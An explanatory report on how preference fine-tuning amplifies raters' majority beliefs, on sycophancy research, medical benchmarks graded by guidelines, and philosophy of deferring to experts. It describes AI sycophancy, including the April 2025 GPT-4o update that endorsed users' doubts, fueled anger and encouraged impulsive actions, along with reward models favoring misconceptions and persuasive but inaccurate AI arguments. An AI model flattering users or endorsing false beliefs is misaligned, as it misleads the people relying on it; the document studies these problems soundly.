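| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

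Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. These forecasts were on record in advance, so hindsight can't have altered them, but the misses aren't independent. Test scores and revenue rose partly because models improved faster than expected, so the table may show one large error several times. The error was understandable. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one.

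Although many forecasters underestimated AI progress, some overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

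The best bots have just matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but superforecasters had among the largest errors about AI. A bot could match them across hundreds of ordinary questions and still share their low expectations of AI. Todd scored only people's forecasts, but putting the same questions to models whose training ended in early 2025, with search turned off, would show whether they had learned the forecasters' mistake.

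## Training on human ratings where raters cannot check the answer

People who rate a language model's answers usually judge each one as soon as they read it, and nobody tells them later whether it was true. They can check a sum themselves, but if the question is what causes depression, most of them have to go by what they already believe, how well the answer is written, or how kind it sounds. Developers then train the model to produce more answers like the ones raters liked.

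### From paired answers to a tuned model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure for preference fine-tuning:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this for a large number of questions.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher.
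4. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In step 3, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the difference between them matters, so if a share p of raters prefers A, the difference that fits best is ln(p / (1 − p)). Most of the methods that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys take only such pairwise preferences as input, with no record of which answer was true.

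If step 4 worked perfectly, the tuned model would give each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the scores dominate. The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced skips the separate reward model but aims at the same result.

### How a majority becomes near unanimity

Suppose that 70% of raters hold a belief they can't check, that every rater prefers the answer that matches their own belief, and that the original model gave each answer half the time. The reward gap between the two answers is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about 5.4, and the model gives that answer about 84% of the time. At β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by about 4,800, and the model gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time.

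| Raters who prefer the answer | Tuned model at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | more than 99.9999% |

The last column is the most realistic, because developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1 (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*). But real training stops short of the exact solution, and two answers usually differ in much more than the belief they express. Even so, the first row suggests that a slight preference among raters could have a large effect.

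Tuning can also override something the original model had right. If the model gave the false answer only 1% of the time before tuning and 70% of raters preferred that answer, tuning at β = 0.1 would raise its share to about 98%. With a large β, the original model matters more than the raters. At β = 1, if 60% of raters preferred an answer that started at 1%, it would rise only to about 1.5%. In the extreme case, the tuned model drops a minority opinion altogether. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two small models.

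Exaggerating the majority's preference is often useful. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in one widely used dataset, much of which researchers attribute to random error. When the disagreement is random, a small β works like a majority vote and removes the noise. Low temperature let chess models outplay their teachers in the same way, and both methods fail when most of the people a model learns from share one mistake.

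Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that controls the variety of answers separately, so a model can give each view in proportion to its support. This is fairer to minority views on questions of opinion, but on a factual question where 70% of raters are wrong, the model would still give the wrong answer 70% of the time.

### The rater's belief and the user's belief

A rater may reward a false answer because the user believes it and the rater thinks a supportive answer is better. This teaches sycophancy, so the model would repeat a mistaken doctrine mainly to users who already accept it. A rater may also reward a false answer because the rater believes it, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calls self-agreement. The model could then learn to repeat the doctrine to everyone. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when the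 person who asked the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

They also show that the strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. If the ratings fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers is the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over all such pairs, where p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose one agreeing answer is compared with ten different corrections. Against nine of them, 55% of raters prefer it, but the tenth correction is so convincing that only 5% do. The average is about −0.11, so the corrections get a higher reward on average, even though most raters preferred the agreeing answer in nine of the ten comparisons. A few very persuasive corrections can therefore outweigh a general preference for agreement, provided raters can recognize what makes them persuasive.

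Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose with the number of answers on those questions and fell on the rest.

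One proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. This requires developers to know which beliefs are false. They know this for quiz questions, but for a doctrine that the whole field accepts, they would already need to have found the mistake.

### Studies from 2023 and 2024

The early evidence that ratings change what models say comes from systems that are now obsolete. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They estimated how much each feature affected the human rater's choice. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favored truthful answers.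 No single feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, which is close to the figure in the first row of the table above.

In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with them with answers that corrected them. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts.

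Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues defined a hard misconception as one that Claude 2 rated as likely to be true, so the hardest ones are the closest thing in their data to a mistake that most sources share. For those, they also used the reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. About 75% of the selected answers still endorsed the misconception, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. So in about half of the cases, a truthful answer was available but the reward model selected one that endorsed the misconception.

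*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* also found a shift in opinions. It compared models' answers with Americans' answers to 1,498 survey questions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which had only pretraining, matched conservatives and liberals about equally well (0.773 and 0.774). The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback, matched both groups less well, and its score fell further for conservatives (0.683) than for liberals (0.721). The groups that tuned models matched best also tended to be more educated and wealthier than those that untuned models matched best. When the survey asked about Joe Biden, text-davinci-003 gave approval a probability of more than 99%, as the formula predicts when a majority of raters lean one way. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and the study had no data on what the raters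 believed.

Raters' opinions can't fully explain why reward models favor left-leaning statements. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on true and false statements instead of preferences. The statements came from TruthfulQA, Wikipedia, science questions and a list of simple facts written by AI. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The lean was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and labor unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes.

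Fulay and colleagues removed the few political examples from the training data. They also checked whether a very simple model, which tracks only short runs of words, would show the same lean, and it did so only for the AI-written facts. The cause is still unclear. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, so one side's statements may have sounded more like a textbook.

The result matters for expert fields because a reward model also scores claims that nobody labeled. Even if doctors correctly labeled a thousand settled questions, the reward model would still have to generalize from those labels to disputed questions. It would probably rely on associations learned from pretraining data, which may contain more support for the older doctrine.

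### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had recognized a problem, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

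The update added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below an answer. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the buttons from the effects of the other changes.

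Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users had liked the model. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

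Flattery is fairly easy to spot, and users of ChatGPT, which had 500 million a week, were complaining about it within days. They would not complain like this about an answer that repeated a field's mistaken doctrine. Someone who asks whether to take a supplement rates the answer after reading it, months before any effect on their health could appear.

### Measurements from 2026

Earlier studies often didn't separate correct agreement from sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two in three collections of human ratings. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the rater had chosen the one that agreed more with the user. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the rater preferred the answer that agreed more, minus the percentage in which the rater preferred the one that agreed less.

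| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Contested factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +9.8 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +7.8 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +1.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with users who are right. This weakens the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter, and it qualifies the result of Sharma and colleagues, who used the first of these datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, so its large figure fits the conjecture about such raters, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the ratings, so they can't say how much tuning would amplify these gaps.

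AI raters can introduce the same pressure. The researchers had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values they chose because these seemed likely to favor sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on such instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 37.9% after training on neutral instructions and 36.9% after training on instructions that favored the opposite of each value. The effect was consistent but small, even with values selected this way.

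Information about the user had a larger effect. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases of 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some recent models are largely free of this kind of sycophancy. As with TruthfulQA, though, a model could pass while endorsing a mistake that the test's labels also contain.

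### Expert raters

Hiring raters who know the subject should remove many popular misconceptions, because a cardiologist will mark down answers that a crowd worker would accept. But it can make things worse when the specialists themselves are wrong. Suppose 90% of specialists accept a mistaken doctrine, while laypeople have never heard of it and choose between the mistaken answer and the correct one at random. If a model starts out giving the mistaken answer 50% of the time, training on laypeople's ratings would leave that rate unchanged, while training on specialists' ratings would raise it to about 99% at β = 0.5.

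Medical benchmarks have the same weakness. In OpenAI's HealthBench, doctors write the criteria for a good answer and GPT-4.1 decides whether each answer meets them. OpenAI found that this grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, reexamined the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had judged whether an answer was factually accurate. The two clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of them.

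To estimate accuracy from these labels, Kaul and Khurshid assumed that all three judges were right whenever they agreed, which happened in 66% of cases. Depending on who was right in the other cases, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%. The clinicians would be about 88% accurate if GPT-4.1 were at 66%, and 78.5% accurate if it were at 100%. This range is too narrow for studying consensus errors, because all three judges could have learned the same mistake.

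Doctors may also rely on guidelines more when writing grading criteria than when treating patients. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria, and by Kaul and Khurshid's analysis, about 86% of those on clinical facts or decisions follow a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of medical practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Some of that gap comes from poor care and some from sensible adjustments to particular patients, but a model trained on the criteria would learn little of either.

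### Grading by what happened to patients

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train medical AI more on patients' records, which show what treatment each patient got and how they fared, and to test it on the results of randomized trials. They found 789 published evaluations of language models in which the task involved treatment. Of these, 702 used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer, and only 16 were reusable tests of treatment decisions that used real outcomes.

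One of their examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart disease and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of one drug, and the diuretic she was taking for it had worsened her low potassium. Her physician stopped the first drug and reduced the diuretic. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that cites guidelines, recommended more of the diuretic. This shows how following a guideline can mean overlooking a patient's history. It is weak evidence about how often that happens, because doctors tend to publish cases that turned out well, and one recovery can't show what another treatment would have done.

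There is a good case for grading by guidelines. Many guidelines summarize randomized trials, so a model that follows them learns indirectly from outcomes, and experts have already discarded the worst studies. The average of many doctors' judgments is also usually more accurate than a typical doctor's judgment. Kaul and Khurshid consider the objection that any medical AI must conform to guidelines and clinicians' consensus before anyone can use it. They reply that AI should help resolve the controversies in medical evidence rather than just pass them on.

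Raw outcomes can be more misleading than guidelines. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 15% in severely ill patients and from 4% to 3% in mildly ill ones. If doctors give it to 900 of 1,000 severe cases and 100 of 1,000 mild ones, 13.8% of treated patients will die, compared with 5.6% of untreated ones. A model trained on those totals would generate advice against a drug that prevents a quarter of deaths. Statistical methods can correct for severity if the records describe it well, but many don't, and Kaul and Khurshid concede that most databases of such records aren't ready for large-scale training.

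Randomized trials avoid this problem, although they may be too small, may exclude the sickest patients, and mainly measure average effects. Developers could test a model by asking it to predict a trial's result before it is published. In 2008, a benchmark based on guidelines would have rewarded a model for recommending long compression stockings after a stroke, while one based on the 2009 trial would have rewarded it for predicting that the stockings would make almost no difference to blood clots. Developers can use this test only for treatments that are put on trial, and doctors may see little reason to run a trial of a treatment they all believe works.

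## Whether repeating expert consensus is a defect or the best available starting point

A model that repeated every medical guideline of 2008 would have been wrong about compression stockings after a stroke, but right about a great many other treatments. Whether repeating the guidelines counts as a defect depends on what else the model could have done. Philosophers have long studied the same problem for people who must decide whether to believe experts in a field they don't know.

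### The case for deference

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer compares three ways of approaching a public controversy: adopting the view of most experts, weighing the arguments personally, or giving up on finding the answer. He likens the first two to measuring instruments, one accurate 80% of the time and the other 60%. Nobody with access to the first instrument would use the second, even if the second were their own eyes.

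When experts agree, someone who works through the arguments and reaches the same conclusion gains nothing in accuracy. If they reach a different conclusion, they are probably wrong, however carefully they have thought, because the experts know more and have spent longer on the question. When experts are divided, Huemer recommends suspending judgment, since an amateur is unlikely to settle what specialists can't.

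He also asks whether a professor should adopt a student's theory of ethics because the student has passed a course in critical thinking and studied the matter sincerely. Few professors would, which suggests they don't much trust the method they teach.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), as Anne Baril explains in a review, Linda Zagzebski argues for a stronger kind of deference. People have to trust their own senses and reasoning, because they can't test these without using them. Other people have similar abilities, so consistency requires some trust in them too. If I judge that following someone is more likely to give me beliefs that survive my later reflection than working things out myself, that person's belief should replace my other reasons, which Zagzebski calls preemption. For example, a patient who adjusts an oncologist's diagnosis on a hunch will usually make it less accurate.

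Baril doubts that trusting oneself is a reason to trust others. Zagzebski defends self-trust partly because it brings inner harmony, but Baril compares this benefit to a cupcake offered for trusting yourself, which would give you no reason to trust anyone else. Preemption, or setting aside all other evidence once an authority has answered a question, is also risky for a language model. A model that treated textbooks this way would ignore a trial that proved a textbook wrong.

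### When agreement is evidence

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) is about a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. The novice can compare their credentials, interests and past records, how well each answers the other's arguments, and how many other experts take each side. Goldman's analysis of the number of experts on each side applies directly to models.

Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. The strength of this evidence is the product of two ratios:

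[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

If experts X and Y each believe 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and they judge independently, each is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true than if it is false, and both are 16 times as likely to believe it. A novice who started at 50% should move to 80% after hearing that X believes the claim, and to 94% after hearing that Y does too. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the novice should stay at 80%. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided Y is no more likely to do so when X is right.

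An answer from a model trained on a field's textbooks can be as useful as the textbooks themselves to someone who hasn't read them. It adds little as a second opinion for someone who has, unless the model would have been less likely to agree if the textbooks were wrong.

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can be informative if the follower is good at choosing whom to follow, as a model would be if it had learned to prefer large trials to opinion pieces.

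Experts can also agree because they share training or financial pressure. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. When a bias affects a whole discipline, a novice who consults more of its members will keep getting the same answer.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best guide to whether to trust them. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether the prediction was right. Novices can judge a record this way only when its claims become easy to check. They have the least evidence in fields without decisive feedback, which are also the fields where a shared mistake can last longest.

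### How incentives keep a field in error

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that how much to trust an institution depends on who gains from correcting it. He defers completely to the market on short-term prices of heavily traded shares. Thousands of skilled people look for errors in those prices and quickly learn whether they were right. Anyone who finds an error can profit by trading on it, which also corrects the price.

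Yudkowsky's contrasting example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Its governors got no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could change its policy. Investors who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected it. So the policy could stay wrong even though many economists knew better. In 2013 the bank started creating more money, and he reports that the economy then grew by 2.3% after a period of decline.

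He admits that he picked a favorable example. One growth figure can't separate the effect of the bank's policy from the effects of everything else that changed, including government spending. Nobel laureates had also criticized the bank, so he was siding with one group of experts against another. The explanation of how errors persist is more convincing than the example, and it fits other fields. A psychologist in 2005 who spent two years failing to reproduce a famous result would have had trouble publishing it, and would have gained little from being right.

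Yudkowsky doesn't recommend distrusting experts in general. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, he warns that people who look for broken incentives will find them everywhere, whether or not a field is mistaken. He once lost a $25 bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, which he had made partly because he had read attacks on string theory.

He also estimates how often a person should expect to do better than the experts. Most people might improve on a whole field's knowledge up to twice in their lives, after years of work. They might combine the work of existing dissenters into a better plan for themselves about once a year. Choosing a side in a dispute between experts is far easier because it doesn't require being able to do the experts' work, and he thinks people can do it often.

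A model faces that easier task in most of the cases where the correction was already in print. With ego depletion, it only had to recognize which side had the better studies, not discover for itself that the effect was doubtful. Huemer allows a similar exception when experts are too biased to weigh the evidence properly, but only for someone who has reason to think they are less biased than the experts. A model trained mainly on those experts' writing would have difficulty meeting that condition.

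### Contradicting the field at every doubt

Huemer assumes a person with ordinary abilities who has seen no important evidence that the experts lack. A current model may have been trained on more of a field's literature than any specialist could read, so it may have better grounds to disagree than that person does. How often it should disagree depends on how accurate its doubts are and how often the field is right.

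Suppose a field treats 1,000 claims as settled, and 900 of them are true. A model flags 80 of the 100 false claims as mistaken, but also flags 90 of the 900 true ones. Only 47% of its 170 flags are on false claims, so contradicting the field on every flagged claim would introduce more mistakes (90) than it corrected (80).

If only 600 of the claims were true, the same model would flag 320 false claims and 60 true ones. 84% of its flags would be right, and contradicting the field would greatly improve its answers.

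| Field's claims that are true | Flagged claims that are false | Accuracy if the model always repeats the field | Accuracy if it contradicts every flagged claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 95% | 89.5% |
| 90% | 47% | 90% | 89% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 88% |
| 60% | 84% | 60% | 86% |

The two policies do equally well when about 89% of the field's claims are true. Above that, reducing false alarms matters more than catching more errors. In the field that is 90% right, only 53% of a model's flags would be correct even if it caught every false claim. Halving its false alarms instead would raise that to 64%. The models Thelwall tested on retractions raised very few false alarms but missed most of the retracted papers.

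An 80% detection rate is probably optimistic for consensus errors, because the model learned from text that contains them. If it flagged only 20% of the false claims, 18% of its flags would be correct in the more reliable field and 57% in the less reliable one. The model also has to estimate how reliable the field is. Replication projects offer some guidance, but researchers don't choose the studies at random, and they test single findings rather than settled doctrines.

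A flag can be useful even when it doesn't justify contradicting the field. In the field that is 90% right, a flagged claim has a 53% chance of being true, and an unflagged one about 98%. A model could report that difference to the user without claiming that the field is wrong.

### One adviser for a billion people

Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 10% chance of being wrong about some treatment, independently of one another. About 100 will be wrong, and patients who compare their doctors' advice can notice the disagreement. If all 1,000 instead rely on one model with the same 10% chance of error, usually none will be wrong, but one time in ten they all will be. Average accuracy is the same, but relying on one model removes the disagreement that might have exposed the mistake. The model makes less difference where doctors already share a doctrine, since a mistaken doctrine would have made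 them all wrong anyway.

Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and that Gemini had more than 900 million and Meta AI had a billion.

Using several models provides less protection against error than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key, because two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question would be counted as sharing an error. People also choose tempting wrong options.

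*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model got 90.5%. Condorcet's theorem predicts better results from voting only when the voters' errors are sufficiently independent.

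In forecasting, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events that people had already forecast on the website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If k forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has error correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

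k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, that is about 1.2. However, the measure overstates how similar the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so two forecasters who gave every event a probability near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they used no information in common.

Spiro also checked whether the models had influenced people. On 179 questions open before and after ChatGPT's release, the crowd's forecasts moved toward the models', but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

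A third comparison fits the idea that the models inherited human errors. Before ChatGPT, people's forecasts were biased in much the same subjects as the models' (a correlation of 0.87). But the correlation covers only five subject areas, and it disappeared in later questions.

### Text that returns to training, and research that follows the model

A model's answers also become articles and web pages, which developers may collect to train later models. Suppose a field abandons a doctrine, and human authors now state it on only 10% of the new pages they write. If models trained on older text write half of all new pages and repeat the doctrine on every one, it appears on 55% of new pages. A later model that adopted the majority view in the new text would repeat a doctrine that most human authors had dropped.

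The same process can spread corrections. Models accept fewer popular psychology myths than people do, so their text on those subjects should reduce the share of writing that repeats them. Developers can also filter out some generated pages or give more weight to dated primary sources. How strongly this feedback affects real doctrines is still uncertain.

Models may also influence researchers before they publish anything. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a March 2026 study in which AI writing suggestions shifted people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. If the same effect occurs in science, a scientist who drafts a review article with such a tool could drift toward the standard view without asking the model about it. The study was about social issues, so it is only indirect evidence.

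Mao's backtest in astronomy is more relevant. GPT-4.1 based some questions on conflicting abstracts and proposed others on its own. Later papers refuted the premises of some questions in the first group but none in the second. Researchers who want a model to help them find a field's mistakes may therefore do better to show it where the field disagrees than to ask it for ideas.

### Moving the public toward expert views

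Without a chatbot, many people would turn to social media rather than a specialist. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* found that the most widely used chatbots steered conversations away from extreme positions and toward those of experts. Grok steered toward the center-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the center-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or the claim that vaccines cause autism, although both beliefs are overrepresented among people who post on social media.

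Conversations with AI can also change people's minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among participants who had little trust in AI. Participants who were persuaded mentioned the AI's factual arguments most often. In a related experiment, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by a similar amount, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special respect for AI.

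This is a benefit, since a patient explanation of why vaccines are safe could prevent deaths. But most readers can't check the facts they receive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants were more likely to reverse their opinion when the AI's answer contained more citations, key facts and statistics. An answer defending a mistaken medical doctrine can contain many of these too. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes experiments in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that models can also persuade people of false claims.

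It is also unclear whether chatbots reduce political division. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 chatbot conversations with the results of deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue after studying it. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but there was no sign that the conversations did. Burn-Murdoch's result was about the direction in which chatbots steer people, which doesn't establish how far people move.

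According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, the writer Dan Williams values models because they can explain expert opinion patiently and without condescension. But he warns that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that models might make society's views less diverse.

### Stating the consensus with its evidence

A model can state what most experts believe, along with when they came to believe it, how good the evidence is, and which informed people disagree and why. In 1970, such a model might have told parents that many books had recommended putting babies to sleep on their front since the 1950s, but that two studies of sudden infant death had found evidence against it. Parents could have acted on that answer even though it didn't declare the books wrong.

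The hard part is deciding which dissent to include. If a model mentions every objection, it will make settled questions look open, and a parent may conclude that scientists are divided about vaccines and autism. A model can better judge dissent by whether the dissenters have evidence of their own, such as a separate trial, and whether their earlier predictions came true. The number of dissenters is a poor guide, for the reason Goldman gives.

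Studies of separate parts of this task suggest that models would often do it badly. In Guan and colleagues' test, GPT-5 rarely switched from old guideline advice to new at the right year. Models that play economists, philosophers or forecasters understate how much their real counterparts disagree.

Even an accurate statement of doubt may have a limited effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports that more confident wording changed how strongly people held a belief but was less likely to reverse their decision. A doctor who reads that the evidence for a treatment is weak may feel less sure and prescribe it anyway. The model would probably be more useful if it tied the doubt to the decision, for example by naming the patients the treatment is least likely to help.

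Researchers could test the approach on old disputes, giving a model only documents from before each one ended. The dissenters should have turned out to be right in half the disputes, and the consensus should have survived in the other half. A good model would describe the evidence for the consensus as weaker in the disputes the dissenters won, while a model that doubted everything would not distinguish between the two groups. The questions should also include ordinary requests for advice that never mention a dispute.
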